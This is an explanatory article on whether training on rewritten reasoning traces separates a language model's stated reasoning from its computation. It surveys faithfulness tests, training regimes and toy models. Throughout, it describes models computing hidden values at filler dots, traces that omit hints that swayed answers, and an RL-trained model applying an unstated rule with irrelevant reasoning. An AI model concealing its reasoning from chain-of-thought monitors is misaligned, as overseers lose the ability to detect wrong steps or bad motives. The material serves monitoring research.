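# Does training on externally rewritten reasoning separate a model's stated reasoning from its computation?

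## What reasoning traces are and how models are trained on them

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes before its final answer. It may be the working for a sum or a few paragraphs comparing two readings of a legal clause. Models tend to solve more multi-step problems when they write a trace. People also read traces to monitor the model, since a trace that matched how the model actually reached its answer would let them spot a wrong step or a bad motive. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation behind the answer.

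Developers also train models on traces. These can come from an outside source (a person, another model, or an editor reworking someone else's text) or from the model being trained. When the model writes its own traces, the developer usually keeps only those that pass some test. Training on outside text raises the worry that a model might learn the wording of good reasoning but still reach its answers some other way. Selecting among the model's own traces is not clearly safe either, because the test may measure the wrong thing.

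### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The trace comes out this way and so does the answer, with no change of mechanism between them. Write q for the question, t for the trace and a for the answer. The model samples t from p(t|q), then a from p(a|q,t). Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, a paper about training a model on its own reasoning, express the chance of an answer as a sum over every trace that might come before it. In the letters used here:

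p(a|q) = Σₜ p(t|q) · p(a|q,t)

The last factor is conditioned on both the question q and the trace t, so a model can take its answer from the trace, work it out directly from the question, or do some of each.

A model can also carry forward information that doesn't appear in the text. Each run passes the tokens through dozens of layers, and every layer computes a vector of numbers at every token position. Attention makes those vectors available at later positions. The text shows only the sampled tokens, so the vectors at a position that shows a dot may encode a number that the model uses later.

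Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, observed this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put a run of dots where the reasoning would go. The dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on two-element sums such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The researchers then translated the vectors at the dots into the nearest vocabulary items. For the sums, one atomic number appeared in the early dots, the other further along, and the total in the last layers just before the answer.

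A number can be present in a vector without the model using it, so the researchers also transplanted the stored vectors at the dots from one problem into another. On sums with a single fact to recall and 100 dots, this raised the donor problem's answer from about rank 96 to about rank 11 among the candidate tokens, and the model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases. The vectors at the dots therefore affected its answer in a way that nobody could recover from the text. These were short puzzles, though, and the same study found a different pattern in ordinary traces. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, each intermediate value appeared in the vectors right before the model wrote it down.

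### Dependence and disclosure

Faithfulness covers two properties that experiments measure separately, dependence and disclosure. Dependence means that cutting the trace short or altering it changes the answer. Disclosure means that the trace names the factors that drove the answer.

The tungsten question shows that an answer can depend on a trace that omits what influenced it, and that a trace can disclose an influence without affecting the answer. Suppose the choices are 78, 80 and 82. The correct answer is 80, because tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6. Suppose also that a model mistakes tungsten for element 76 and answers 82, but answers 80 when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 80. The remark has then changed the model's answer. The trace might read "Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6. 74 + 6 = 80." If replacing 74 with 76 in the trace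 changes the answer to 82, the answer depends on the trace, even though the trace doesn't mention the professor. The trace might instead read "The professor says 80, and I will go with that." This fully discloses the professor's influence, but the model may still answer 80 if the sentence is deleted, because the remark is still in the prompt.

In released models too, a reasoning trace can influence the answer without the model disclosing that influence. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted sentences in traces that changed the models' answers, and the models seldom admitted this when asked why they had given those answers. Decoupling means that training has reduced dependence, disclosure or both.

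### How researchers test for them

Most tests of whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning go back to a 2023 paper by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

Their truncation test cuts the trace after each sentence, asks for an answer at once, and counts how often that answer matches the one given after the full trace. If a model has written only "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" and then answers 50 instead of 120, it depended on the missing line. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did, probably because the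 larger model could often solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to compare a model before and after training. A model that gets better at a task may score lower on dependence simply because it no longer needs to write the steps down.

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason an answer may stay the same when a step is deleted from the text: the knowledge remains in the network's weights, and the model can rebuild the step from it. The paper argues that truncation therefore measures how far the answer follows the text (contextual faithfulness), but not whether the text matches what the weights do (parametric faithfulness). Its own test erases the content of one step from the weights by further training, then has the model answer the question without a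 trace. If the answer changes while answers to other questions hold steady, the step corresponded to something the model used. The test gives only a lower bound on parametric faithfulness, because a model may have several ways to reach the same answer and lose just one.

Besides truncating traces, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into them. A second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to make it wrong, and the first model continued from there. In one algebra problem, the trace should have taken 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The altered trace took 20% of 30%, which gave 6%. That was not among the choices, and the model answered 4.67%. The question sets ranked almost the same as they had under truncation. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have noticed the error and corrected for it. A changed answer is not conclusive either. Tutek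 and colleagues note that a planted mistake can pull the model away from the reasoning it would otherwise have followed, in which case the test measures whether the model follows text it did not write.

Paraphrase tests check for information hidden in the choice of words. A model that cannot see the question rewords the start of the trace, and the original model continues from the new wording. If accuracy dropped, the original model would have been relying partly on the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues found accuracy almost unchanged. But a trace that the model ignores would also pass the test, and so would a trace with a code that survives rewording, such as one based on the order of the points.

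The filler test replaces the whole trace with dots or other meaningless text. Higher accuracy than with no trace at all would mean that the model can use the extra positions for computation it doesn't write down. Lanham and colleagues found no gain in 2023. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, but commercial models of the time gained nothing from it on ordinary benchmarks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that many of the 13 frontier models it tested do benefit, by up to 13 percentage points, with no special training.

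Such a gain may not come from extra calculation. On one multiplication task, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, and the benefit remained, so it cannot have come from work on the problem at those positions. Filler may sometimes help by shifting attention or position instead. Even a model that can calculate over dots may not do so when it writes a normal trace, which is the case that matters for interpreting traces.

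*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the standard test of whether a model's reasoning trace discloses what influenced its answer. Researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint toward a different answer, such as a professor's remark, a line of metadata or a black square beside one option. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and score each one 1 if the trace mentions the hint and 0 if it does not. On three small models, at least 80% of these cases scored 0.

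Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have read too much into such figures. When they replaced traces that didn't mention the hint with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The traces therefore often affected the answer even though they left out the hint. They also drew 128 samples per question to test whether traces left out the hint simply because they were short. With the professor's remark, one model had a chance of nearly 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, extra samples made little difference. Brevity is thus a plausible reason for omitting the professor's remark, but a poor explanation for omitting the other two hints. Even when brevity is the reason, a supervisor normally sees only one trace and may not learn of the hint from it.

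The score also depends on whether the tester reads the trace or the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. Keywords for the hint appeared in about 88% of the traces but in only 33% of the visible answers that followed. A keyword is weak evidence of disclosure, because a model can mention a hint in passing while it checks its work. Scores are also hard to compare between models, because they count only the cases where the hint worked. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested twelve open-weight models, hints changed the answer 20% of the time in the least suggestible model and 45% in the most suggestible, so the models' disclosure rates describe different sets of questions. A hint test also covers only the influence that the tester planted, so a model could disclose every planted hint and still leave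 out everything else that influenced its answers.

### The loss that trains a model on given text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that a model gives to some target text. With a trace and an answer as the target, training lowers this loss:

L = −log p(t|q) − log p(a|q,t)

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes the same quantity as one joint term, −log p(a,t|q), which the product rule of probability splits into a trace term and an answer term. The trace term is a sum over the trace's tokens. If a trace has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the trace term is 20 × 0.693, or about 13.9. If the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.9, the answer term is about 0.1. Real traces run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the trace usually accounts for nearly all of the loss.

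During SFT, the model predicts each token of the target from the target tokens before it, without sampling any text of its own. Training adjusts the weights to make the target's tokens more probable, and the loss falls whenever they do, however the model computes its predictions. The loss doesn't measure whether the writer of the trace t reached the answer a by the reasoning in t, or whether the model being trained does.

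### Who writes and who scores

*On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from the AI company Thinking Machines, sorts training methods by where the text comes from. On-policy methods train a model on text it generates itself, while off-policy methods train it to imitate text from an outside source.

The simplest off-policy method is SFT on a teacher's traces. This is a form of distillation, the general name for training a student model on a teacher's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's first well-known reasoning models, reports fine-tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Distillation has a known weakness, according to Thinking Machines, because the student learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student later makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in a situation it wasn't trained on and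 can move further off course with each token.

Rejection sampling keeps the same loss and changes the writer. In STaR the researchers gave a 6-billion-parameter model ten worked examples and had it write a trace and an answer for every problem in a training set. They threw out the samples with wrong answers, fine-tuned on the rest, and went round again with the improved model as the writer. (Each round retrained the original model from scratch on the new samples, so even this loop is only approximately on-policy.)

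The loop stalls on problems the model never solves, because they contribute no samples. For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues used a method they call rationalization. They put the correct answer in the prompt, had the model write a trace leading to it, and then removed the answer from the prompt before training, as though the model had solved the problem without it. With rationalization, the model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, about the same as a model 30 times larger that others had trained to answer directly. Rationalization makes STaR a mixed case, because the model still writes the trace itself but does so given both the question q and the answer a, while training raises the trace's probability given q alone.

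In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model also writes its own outputs, but training uses a reward instead of a target text. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question and rewarded correct final answers, with an added reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags. The algorithm computes a weight for each output by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 outputs are correct and correctness alone counts, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token in an output more or less likely according to that single weight. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

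Unlike R1-Zero, the released model, R1, was trained with a reward that depended partly on the content of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for keeping the trace in one language and a safety model that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Other released models that people describe as trained on outcomes may also have had rewards that depended partly on their traces.

On-policy distillation splits the two jobs. The student writes and the teacher scores every token, by the difference between the log-probabilities that student and teacher give it:

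log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

Averaged over the student's own samples, this score is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's behaviour differs from the teacher's. Training reduces it. Thinking Machines show the scores for a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student got wrong because it treated the puzzle as plain arithmetic and ignored that the ice melts. The tokens that began each mistaken line of reasoning received heavy penalties. The wrong final answer received none, because the teacher would also have been likely to produce it after that trace.

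| Regime | Who writes the trace | What signal trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher-written traces | A person or another model | The probability of each token in the given text |
| SFT on edited traces | Any author, then an editor | The same |
| Rejection sampling, as in STaR | The model, seeing only the question | The same, on samples with a correct answer |
| STaR's rationalization | The model, seeing question and answer | The same |
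| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | The model | One reward per output, for the final answer |
| On-policy distillation | The student model | A teacher's score for each token |

SFT on a teacher's traces and reinforcement learning differ in both who writes the traces and which loss is used, so a gap in faithfulness between the two resulting models could come from either. Comparing rejection sampling with SFT on a teacher's traces is cleaner because both use the same loss. But the filter in rejection sampling tends to leave too few hard questions in the model's own set, unless the researchers also match the questions.

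### Five kinds of rewriting

A rewritten trace is one that somebody other than the model in training has changed or replaced before it is used as a training target. Developers do this routinely. According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), they commonly have other companies' models correct the grammar of a teacher's traces and rearrange the steps into a tidier format before distillation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says many models start from reasoning data "heavily filtered and polished from existing models". For R1, DeepSeek had human annotators and then a language model rework early traces into a more conversational style. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) edits a student model's own draft traces using supporting evidence, then trains the student on the result.

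However, "rewriting" covers very different operations. In the earlier tungsten example, the prompt includes the professor's remark, and the model would have answered 82 without it. Suppose the model's trace was "The professor says 80. Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6. 74 + 6 = 80." The trace would pass an ordinary filter because the answer is correct.

Rewording changes the phrasing but keeps everything the original disclosed, as in "A professor favours 80. Tungsten's number is 74 and carbon's is 6, which makes 80."

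Deleting steps leaves a shorter trace: "The professor says 80. The two numbers add up to 80." A student model that learns to write this has to either find and add the atomic numbers inside the network or copy the total from the professor's remark, and readers can no longer tell from the text which it did.

If an editor removes the real reason from the trace, the remaining text is "Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6. 74 + 6 = 80." The arithmetic is correct, but the trace no longer includes what decided the answer. An editor could do this without intending to conceal anything, since someone told to cut irrelevant remarks from a chemistry solution would very likely cut the mention of the professor first.

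A writer explaining a known answer gets the question and the answer, "80", and produces reasoning that arrives at 80 without seeing what the model did. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gives GPT-5-mini a question with its correct answer and prompts it for a short summary of the steps, beginning with "Okay, ", which makes the summary sound like thinking in progress. *TraceForge* (2026) likewise keeps a strong teacher's answer and writes new reasoning for it in the style of the student's own model family. Cetin and colleagues train a teacher to write the explanations. The teacher sees the solution and is rewarded when its explanation makes that solution more probable to a student, minus a penalty for tokens to which the student assigns low probability given only the question. The penalty is meant to discourage steps that only make sense to someone who already knows the answer.

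For tungsten, such a writer might well produce the same sentences that were left after the professor's removal. SFT would treat both versions identically, because the loss depends on the words and not on how they were produced. Any difference in how these procedures affect the model has to come from the texts they tend to produce over many examples.

The opposite edit adds a real reason that the trace left out. Suppose the model had written only the arithmetic. An editor who had also run the question without the professor's remark, and had seen the model answer 82, could add, "I would have said 82, but the professor's view moved me to 80." Unlike the other four edits, this one requires the editor to know what drove the answer. The trace alone doesn't show that, so the evidence has to come from an experiment on the model, such as a hint test.

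## Why rewriting might separate text from computation, and why selection might too

A 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, includes a short argument for selecting traces rather than rewriting them. The discussion is in the comments on *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?*, a post by Alek Westover, Vivek Hebbar and egan. The post discusses how fine-tuning would change if models stopped reasoning in readable language, because developers could then no longer write good reasoning themselves and train on it. A commenter, williawa, replied that developers would lose little apart from the ability to monitor the model.

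In williawa's argument, training normally acts on a model's outputs and does not distinguish between the processes that could have produced them. The reasoning trace is an exception because it seems to be "load-bearing", so changing it might change why a model does things. But williawa thought changing the trace was very risky, and advised doing it early in training, sparingly, only for things that matter, and "softly". Soft methods are reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, which mostly make a model do more of what it already sometimes does. The method williawa wanted to avoid is collecting questions, traces and answers, rewriting the traces, and training on the new traces with the old answers.

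The comment includes neither an experiment nor an explicit mechanism, but the likely mechanism is that rewriting pairs an answer with a trace that did not produce it. The original answer came from whatever computation accompanied the original trace, and the edit changes only the trace. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to write one thing and compute another.

Another participant, apparently one of the post's authors, took the opposing view. They thought it reasonable to favour traces that appear to reason about the developer's written specification, to penalise traces that use words in strange ways, and to do such shaping more with SFT than with reinforcement learning. They conceded that simply training a model not to mention cheating fails. They thought stronger pressure towards faithfulness might work, but had no method to propose, and they agreed that developers should mostly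 avoid the practice for now.

The two positions were closer than they sound. Both of the opponent's examples select among traces that the model wrote, so neither involves rewriting. The selection depends on how the trace looks, and williawa doubted that even this filter was needed. In williawa's experiments with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written specification, 80–90% of unfiltered traces mentioned the relevant parts of the specification. Filtering helped mainly when a model trained on single exchanges moved to longer conversations, where filtering might raise the share of traces with such mentions from about 50% to 90%. These are rough figures from a forum comment, and a model can mention a specification without following it.

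### How soft selection is

The word "softly" can be made exact. Suppose a developer samples traces from a model and fine-tunes the model on all of them, with no filter. On average nothing changes, because the model already gives each trace the probability with which it turns up in the samples:

Σₜ p(t|q) · ∇log p(t|q) = ∇ Σₜ p(t|q) = ∇1 = 0

All the training signal therefore comes from the filter. If a fraction c of outputs passes, the kept outputs differ from the model's ordinary ones by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of −log c. With 65% passing, that is 0.43, which is also the most that training can lower the average loss per output on new outputs that pass the filter. By comparison, if the model's loss on a 500-token outside trace is just 0.1 higher per token than on its own text, the total difference is 50, over a hundred times as much.

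So one round of selection requires a far smaller change than imitation does. But most of the 50 might be spelling, tone and layout, which don't affect how the model gets its answer. And a small change can still be in a bad direction, especially if the developer repeats the selection.

### Two routes to an answer

Training could tie the text to the computation or separate them, depending on whether it favours taking the answer from the trace or from the question. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished these two routes by altering either the trace or the instructions and checking whether accuracy changed.

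The answers of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, depended on its reasoning trace in some tasks but not detectably in others. On school word problems, putting random numbers into the trace cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a misleading suggestion in the instructions made no difference. Bao and colleagues describe this as a causal chain, in which the question shapes the trace and the trace determines the answer. When the model added long numbers, random numbers in the trace cut accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but a misleading suggestion cut it to 23%. Here the question was a common cause of the trace and the answer, and the trace had no detectable effect on the answer. On other tasks, the question affected the answer both directly and through the trace.

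A toy model shows how training might shift the balance. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let r be the probability that the text route gives to the target answer, d the probability that the direct route gives to it, and w the weight on the text route:

p(a) = w·r + (1−w)·d

SFT raises log p(a), so the push on w is the derivative:

(r − d) / (w·r + (1−w)·d)

The push is positive when the text predicts the target answer better than the question alone does, and the formula has no term for who wrote the text.

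With w = 0.5 and d = 0.6, a trace that supports the answer might give r = 0.97 and a push of 0.37/0.785, or about +0.47. Now suppose the model wrote "Tungsten is element 76 and carbon is element 6. 76 + 6 = 82" and answered 82. An editor corrects the trace to 74 + 6 = 80 but leaves the answer as 82. The text then contradicts the target, r falls to perhaps 0.01, and the push is −0.59/0.305, or about −1.93. One such example cancels about four with supporting traces, so the average push turns negative once roughly 20% of examples contradict their answers. If the edited text instead gives no indication of which of four options is right, r is 0.25 and the push is −0.82, so the average turns negative once about 36% of examples are of this kind.

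These thresholds apply at w = 0.5, and training carries on from there. Holding r and d fixed, the weight settles where the average push is zero, or at one end of its range:

| Share of examples edited | Final weight on the text, if edits contradict the answer | Final weight on the text, if edits are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.71 |
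| 40% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.05 |

The thresholds also depend heavily on how difficult the question is. If the direct route already gives the answer a probability of 0.95, following the text gains almost nothing, and at w = 0.5 the push turns negative once about 1% of examples are contradictory. If the direct route gives the answer a probability of only 0.2, the push turns negative at about 42%. On this account, careless editing does the most damage on easy questions, which the model could have answered without a reasoning trace.

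The result is different if an editor removes the mention of the professor from a trace but leaves correct arithmetic leading to 80. The remaining text supports the answer, so r stays high and the weight on the text rises. But the trace term of the loss trains the model to leave out mentions of professors. Disclosure falls while dependence stays the same or rises, so a truncation test would miss the problem.

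### Changing the answer along with the text

If the harm comes from contradiction, an editor could avoid it by changing the answer to match the new trace. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *CASE*, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write two traces for each question, one leading to the usual answer and one to a different answer. A model that ignores the trace cannot fit both answers. In the toy model, the direct route can give the two answers an average probability of at most 0.5, while the text route can give each a probability of 0.97, so training always pushes the model towards the text route.

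CASE also trains on questions with a misleading cue added and questions with the content removed, both paired with the original trace and answer. On the altered examples, it trains only the answer tokens, so the model learns to follow a strange trace but not to write one.

The training moved Llama-3.1-8B in the expected direction on a set of easy science questions. When the researchers swapped in a trace for another answer, the model changed its answer 99.4% of the time, up from 96.2%. When they kept the trace and swapped the question, it changed its answer 23% of the time, down from 36%. But when they replaced the trace with dots, it changed its answer only 7.8% of the time, up from 4.2%. That figure reached 64% only when the researchers also blocked the answer tokens from attending to the question. Training on text from another model therefore raised the model's dependence on the trace,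 which counts against the idea that outside authorship must lower it. The small increase in the dots test also suggests that a model can learn to follow a trace when there is one and still be able to answer without one.

The reverse mismatch, a model's own reasoning with someone else's answer, is also harmful. *An empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, a follow-up to the LessWrong post, found that training on such pairs lowered a model's ability, and that filtering out the pairs whose reasoning and answer disagreed removed the loss.

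### An experiment with corrupted steps

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) report the closest real counterpart to the toy model. They trained three-layer networks from scratch on two million lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.) In some of the lines, they replaced the intermediate result, here 18, with a random number and kept the final answer, which is a minimal version of rewriting the reasoning. After training, they changed the intermediate result in the network's own step and checked whether its answer changed too.

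When the training lines had no errors, the answers followed the written step, although a network that went straight from the question to the answer would have fitted the data equally well. As the researchers corrupted more steps, the answers kept following them up to a threshold, then quickly stopped. This threshold was somewhat past the point where skipping the step would have given a slightly lower loss. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a preference for simple rules, because getting the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. When they changed the question so that it took three, the answers kept following the step at higher levels of corruption. This matches what the toy model implies about hard questions.

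A program wrote all of this data, so all of it was off-policy, yet networks trained on the cleanest version still followed their traces closely. But we shouldn't assume the threshold would be the same size in large models, because these networks were trained only on modular arithmetic, and random numbers are a cruder kind of error than an editor would make.

Training time also mattered. When 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions were corrupted, a network at first followed the step and later ignored it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong infer that long fine-tuning may reduce faithfulness. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), which also trained transformers on traces, found that correct answers with wrong traces appeared partway through training, but that traces and answers later became consistent. The permanent errors in the arithmetic data may explain the difference, because they kept the text unreliable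 throughout training. The two papers also measured different things. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* compared the trace with the answer and did not rely on altering the trace to see the effect.

### Selecting on correct answers

Selection avoids the editor's mistakes, but it can also favour the direct route, because a filter that keeps correct answers favours whichever route is right more often. Suppose half of a model's answers come from the text and half directly from the question, and that the text route is right 70% of the time and the direct route 60%. The filter keeps 35 samples in 100 from the text route and 30 from the direct route, so the text route's share rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

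If the direct route ignores the trace, 30% of its correct answers appear next to wrong text. These make up 9 of the 65 kept samples, or about 14%. They are contradictory examples like those a careless editor creates, except that the model generated them itself. Since 14% is below the 20% threshold for d = 0.6, fine-tuning on the kept samples would still push the weight towards the text.

If the text route is instead right 50% of the time and the direct route 90%, as might happen when a model recalls a fact reliably but explains it poorly, the text route's share drops to 0.36, and about 32% of the kept samples have wrong text. Selection increases the share of whichever route is more accurate. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on and the accuracies stay fixed, five rounds would raise the text route's share to 0.68 in the first example and lower it to 0.05 in this one.

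STaR's rationalization makes this worse because it puts the correct answer in the prompt, where the direct route can copy it and always be right. If the text route is still right 70% of the time, its share of the kept samples falls to 41%, and about 18% of the kept samples have wrong text, even though the model wrote every word.

It is hard to tell by reading how often real models produce such samples, because a fluent trace can hide a bad step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) therefore uses iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems. Each problem comes with a record of every quantity and how it depends on the others, so a program can check each trace for errors. The paper points out that the reward for Kimi K1.5, another Chinese reasoning model, depended largely on the final answer, as R1-Zero's did.

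Filtering traces by their answers also puts no direct pressure on disclosure. If 30% of a model's traces mention the professor, and mentioning him is unrelated to being right, 30% of the kept traces will mention him. An editor who cuts every mention reduces the figure to zero in one pass. But a low rate can persist through selection indefinitely, and reinforcement learning can create new influences that the model never mentions. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, describes an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a model approved or refused loans and was rewarded for following a crude rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned to apply the rule without stating it and wrote irrelevant reasoning instead. Its reward didn't depend on whether it stated the rule. Because the whole output shares one reward, training also reinforces useless reasoning that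 happens to precede a rewarded decision.

Who writes the trace may also matter less than how the weights are updated on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning can raise reward while leaving models' use of shortcuts largely unstated. The paper changes only the rule for updating the weights, not the sampled outputs or rewards. Models trained this way routed more of their shortcut behaviour through the trace, where a reader could see it. Both versions train on the model's own text, so the source of the text cannot explain the difference.

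### What a deleted step asks of the student

An edit can also leave a gap in a trace without introducing a contradiction. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408." The model could get 408 by adding two numbers it had already written. If an editor cuts everything but "17 × 24 = 408", the student has to produce 408 from the question alone.

Most of the loss comes from that jump. If the model gives each of the three results a probability of 0.95 when it writes out the working, they add about 0.15 to the loss in total. If it gives 408 a probability of only 0.05 without the working, that result alone adds 3.0. Training can reduce this loss by teaching the network to multiply internally, by making it memorise the product, or by making it more likely to state a precise number it has no basis for. The fine-tuning experiments on unknown facts are relevant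 to the last possibility.

If the student learns to multiply internally, its accuracy holds up but its dependence falls, even when it still writes out the partial products.

Some researchers have deliberately removed steps to teach models to answer with less written reasoning. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) first trains a model on complete traces, then deletes a few more tokens at each stage until the model goes straight from question to answer. The gradual schedule matters because training was unstable when the target changed abruptly. To smooth the change between stages, the model also occasionally trains on slightly shorter traces than scheduled. *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024) trains models to answer in a stated number of steps, using examples in which people have left steps out or a program has merged or dropped them at random. An ordinary editor who shortens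 traces provides neither a gradual schedule nor a stated number of steps, so the model is trained on jumps it can't yet make.

But not every deletion creates a jump. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which an early "Wait" introduced a useful check, while another near the end led the model to question a step it had already confirmed, which used about 700 tokens. Their reinforcement learning method, which discourages such passages, cut the average output of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6,252 tokens to 1,476 on four mathematics sets, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. The argument about missing steps therefore applies only to steps that a later part of the trace or the answer relied on. Steady accuracy also doesn't show whether the answers still depend on the shorter traces, since the model could be doing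 some of the removed work internally.

### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy model, training can change the weight w without changing anything else. In a real network, the same parameters produce both the trace and the answer. The trace accounts for nearly all of the loss in SFT, so the largest effect on how a model answers could be a side effect of learning to write the trace. Training may also change r and d. Even correct traces that support their answers can teach a model facts that let it answer directly, which lowers its dependence on the trace.

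A real model might not use the same weight for every question either. Partway through training, the networks of Wang, Alazali and Zhong for a time compared the step with the question. When the two agreed, the networks gave the shared answer, and when they didn't, the networks spread their probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. A fixed mixture of two confident routes could not produce that spread. A large model might likewise follow traces that look like its own and rely less on ones that look edited. Training on edited traces would then have little effect on how it uses its own.

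A trace also has many tokens, and a model can bypass the text at any of them. For example, it may derive the last line from the line before it, but have guessed that earlier line. The toy model covers only questions like those in training, so it doesn't address generalisation. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. It examines how far a model can reason correctly beyond the number of steps in its training traces, and when its reasoning becomes unstable.

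### What each account predicts

The arguments above give different explanations for decoupling, and they disagree about what experiments should find.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an outside source | Dependence falls even if a rewrite keeps every step and every reason | A careful paraphrase does no harm |
| Text that doesn't support the answer | Dependence falls as mismatched examples increase, soonest on easy questions, and recovers if the editor changes the answer to match | Dependence falls equally when text and answer agree |
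| Missing steps | Where the model can learn the jump, accuracy holds and dependence falls; where it can't, it guesses more | Cutting necessary steps has the same effect as cutting repetition |
| Missing reasons | Disclosure falls while dependence holds | Models go on mentioning influences that editors removed |
| Selection on correct answers | Dependence rises where the text is the more accurate route and falls where the direct route is | Dependence moves the same way on both kinds of task |

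Bao and colleagues reported that the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning methods of their time both weakened the link from trace to answer, and the answer's dependence on the trace also fell in some more recent reinforcement learning runs. Neither result can be matched to a single row of the table. Training on paraphrases that keep every step would be more informative, because the outside source would be the only remaining explanation for a fall in faithfulness. Ordinary editing is harder to interpret. An editor who polishes a trace usually shortens it too, and may drop a remark about a professor, so the outside source, the shortening and the omission could any or all be responsible for a later fall in faithfulness.

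## What fine-tuning on unknown facts shows about hallucination

An edited trace that jumps straight to 17 × 24 = 408 trains the student to write a number it may be unable to compute. Researchers who study factual errors have looked at a similar case, in which a model trains on text stating facts it has not learned. One long-standing view is that this teaches the model to state things without grounds, which is one form of hallucination. If the same holds for reasoning, training on traces written by others could teach a model to write steps that its own computation does not support.

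### Where the idea came from

Leo Gao made the argument in 2021 in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate expert demonstrations, as SFT does. The trouble is that the expert may know things the model doesn't. Suppose a person looks out of the window and writes "It's raining, so take an umbrella." A model has no window, so the best it can do is announce rain about as often as it rains, in the same confident tone. In symbols, with x for the text and h for what the expert had seen:

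P(x) = Σₕ P(x|h) · P(h)

When a model samples x this way, it in effect guesses h and then writes as though it had observed h. Gao pointed out that this failure is silent and that it applies to skills as well as facts. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator too rarely. He also worried that a model might insert false assumptions into its own thoughts, which is similar to the case of a reasoning trace.

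John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. If the graph includes the genre of Star Wars, training on a question about it teaches the model to give answers it has stored. If the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, training on the correct answer, "Solo", can teach the model to make up answers when it has none stored. Schulman expected the same problem when a smaller model is trained on data written by a stronger one, because the smaller model has fewer facts stored.

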